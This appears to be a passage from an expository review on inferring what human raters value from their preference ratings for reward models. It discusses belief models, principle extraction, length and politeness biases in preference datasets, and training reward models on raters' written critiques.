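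Some ambiguity can remain even if the belief model is exactly right. Suppose some replies contain a link that exposes another customer's address, and no rater opens the link. The raters believe this feature has zero strength in every reply, so their ratings would be the same whether its worth was −100 or +100. In general, two sets of worths fit the ratings equally well if they agree on the value of every reply as the raters saw it. The ambiguity does harm only if the two sets disagree about the real value of something the system can do.

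Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no such harmful difference remains. They prove that it is complete if adding and subtracting multiples of the beliefs raters formed can produce the features of every possible behaviour. To help meet this condition for the leaked address, the company could show raters two replies that look equally accurate and tell them that one exposes an address. If they evaluate the harmless reply at 1 and the other at −4, a leak lowers a reply's value by 5 points, and the company can subtract 5 for any real leak. This works even if the company invented the leak it showed raters, because only their belief enters the calculation. Features that always occur together in fixed proportions do not need separate worths, since the ambiguity between them never affects a real reply.

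In practice, nobody can list all the features a rater has in mind, let alone their strengths. Lang and Forré therefore accept a rough belief model, provided it is complete and can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows. They suggest building such models from the internal features of large language models, but report no experiments. Simple linear formulas may be able to translate those features into the raters' concepts.

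The method needs assumptions about the rater as well as facts about her. Which row of the table is right depends on what she believed, and the company can ask her what the returns deadline is. If she says 30 days, that favours the second row. But her answer is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes applies to it too. The company has to assume that she answered sincerely and that her belief about the deadline influenced her choice in a sensible way, which almost everyone would accept.

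The formula also assumes that every mistake is in the strengths, not the worths. It can correct a misinformed rater, much as giving her the policy would, but not one who sees a reply accurately and likes it for a bad reason. This limit makes the method attractive to people wary of imposing values on raters.

### Principles read out of choices

Other researchers look for patterns in the ratings themselves and put them into words. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues had a language model propose principles that might explain a set of choices, then kept those that best helped a language model reproduce the choices. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues instead learned features that distinguish one reply from another and tested which predict what people choose. They found, for example, that visitors to a public site for comparing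 chatbots tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic replies. When they relabelled the harmful examples before training, the resulting model was safer.

The voters tend to vote against refusals, and they presumably meant what they chose, so relabelling their votes requires a standard other than the votes themselves. Someone who only wanted to match the voters' behaviour could use the method to describe the votes but would have no grounds for reversing them.

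Ordinary traits raise the same issue. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly raters in three datasets favoured replies with various traits, where a positive figure means that replies with the trait tended to win. Wordiness scored 0.34 in MultiPref, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in votes from a chatbot arena. Politeness scored 0.14, 0.15 and 0.01 respectively. If a company extracts the principles that best predict its ratings, "prefer the longer reply" will often rank high, as it did for the support company.

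Some people want long replies. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what participants said they cared about with what they rated highly. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey did not cover, were at least as strongly associated with ratings as textual measures of the qualities it did cover. But participants who asked in writing for longer answers gave length more weight in their ratings, and those who asked for shorter ones gave it less. These participants seem to care about length, and a company that removed its influence from everyone's ratings would be overruling them. The study had a median of only six conversations per person, so its estimates of each person's weights were poor, and using them to decide which individuals really value length would be risky.

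A language model may also add its own judgements when it names a pattern. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) includes a prompt instructing a language model to choose, from a list, the feature that an arbitrary person was likely prioritising when they selected a reply. This presupposes that the person was prioritising something on the list. The language model would assign a priority each time to the rater who gave a greeting 10, 50 and 100.

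*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applied a similar idea to a reward model's internal features. The researchers collected texts that activated each feature and had GPT-4o describe what the texts had in common. GPT-4o described one feature as corresponding to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. The paper calls a feature positive if its activity correlates with human preferences, and adds that positive features often reflect desirable behaviour. Anyone can check the correlation against the ratings, but the claim about desirable behaviour depends on an opinion about which behaviour is desirable. The ethics feature might also respond to a cautious tone as much as to respect for privacy.

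### Training on written reasons

The company could also ask raters to explain their choices in writing, and train on the explanations as well as the choices. Wang, Wang and colleagues do this in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) with generative reward models, which write a critique of two replies before picking one. Because there are only two replies, such a model can easily pick the right one for a poor reason. On a set of human ratings with written explanations, Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique did not match the human one in 26 per cent of the cases where it picked the right reply. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure was 34 per cent.

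In one example, two replies try to comfort a friend who has lost his job. A human critic objected that the cheerful reply dismissed the friend's feelings, but the model's critique praised the reply's upbeat energy. A wrong critique like this can lead to wrong choices later, when a cheerful reply is compared with one that deals with the friend's distress in some other way.

To discourage this, Wang and colleagues give the model a reward of 0 for the wrong choice, 1 for the right choice, and a bonus of up to 1 more if its critique also overlaps enough with the human one. They measure the overlap by

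F1 = 2 × shared points / (points in the human critique + points in the model's critique),

and pay the bonus if F1 is above 0.5. If a rater makes three points, the model makes two and they share one, F1 is 2 / 5 = 0.4 and the model gets no bonus. If they share two, F1 is 0.8 and it does. Written critiques are expensive, so a second model learns to predict the bonus for ratings that lack them.

The gain in predicting choices was modest. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 61.6 per cent across seven test sets without the bonus. The paper reports an average of 64.8 per cent with the bonus, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4, so the improvement was about two points. The difference was larger when the researchers used the reward models to train a chatbot. Four AI judges preferred the version trained with human critiques in 52 per cent of comparisons and the other version in 39 per cent,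 and the rest were ties. The preferred version also wrote shorter replies, so the judges were not just rewarding length.

These results give the behaviour-matcher a reason to collect explanations, since explanations help a model predict raters' choices. On that view, a critique matters only as further evidence about those choices, and a model that picks the right reply for the wrong reason has made no error until it mispredicts a choice. Reason-based interpretation implies that the model has already misinterpreted the rater, because her reason is part of what she valued.

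Raters' explanations don't reliably show what influenced their choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that people's stated reasons reflected how they perceived the replies more than measured features of the text. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) compared the features that participants reported using with those that predicted their choices. Even participants whose choices depended on very few features tended to report that more of them were relevant. If a rater writes "more accurate" but tends to choose longer replies, she may value accuracy and be misled by length, or she may like long replies and give a reason that sounds better. Someone has to decide how far to trust her explanation, and a charitable interpreter will trust it more than an engineer who only wants to predict her next choice.

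Wang and colleagues also count only the core points of each critique, leaving out those that a language model, GPT-5 mini, classifies as nitpicking. On 49 examples that the researchers had labelled by hand, this method matched their verdict on whether a critique was correct 86 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent when the same model counted every point. The selection therefore brings the training closer to the researchers' idea of a good critique. That may well be an improvement, but the standard did not come from the raters, and GPT-5 mini applies it without information from them about which of their points they thought mattered.

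The raters who chose the reply with a joke about a customer's spelling could honestly explain that it was funny. A model trained on their explanations would learn to look for such jokes and praise them in its critiques. To discard those ratings, the company would still need a standard that the raters did not share.
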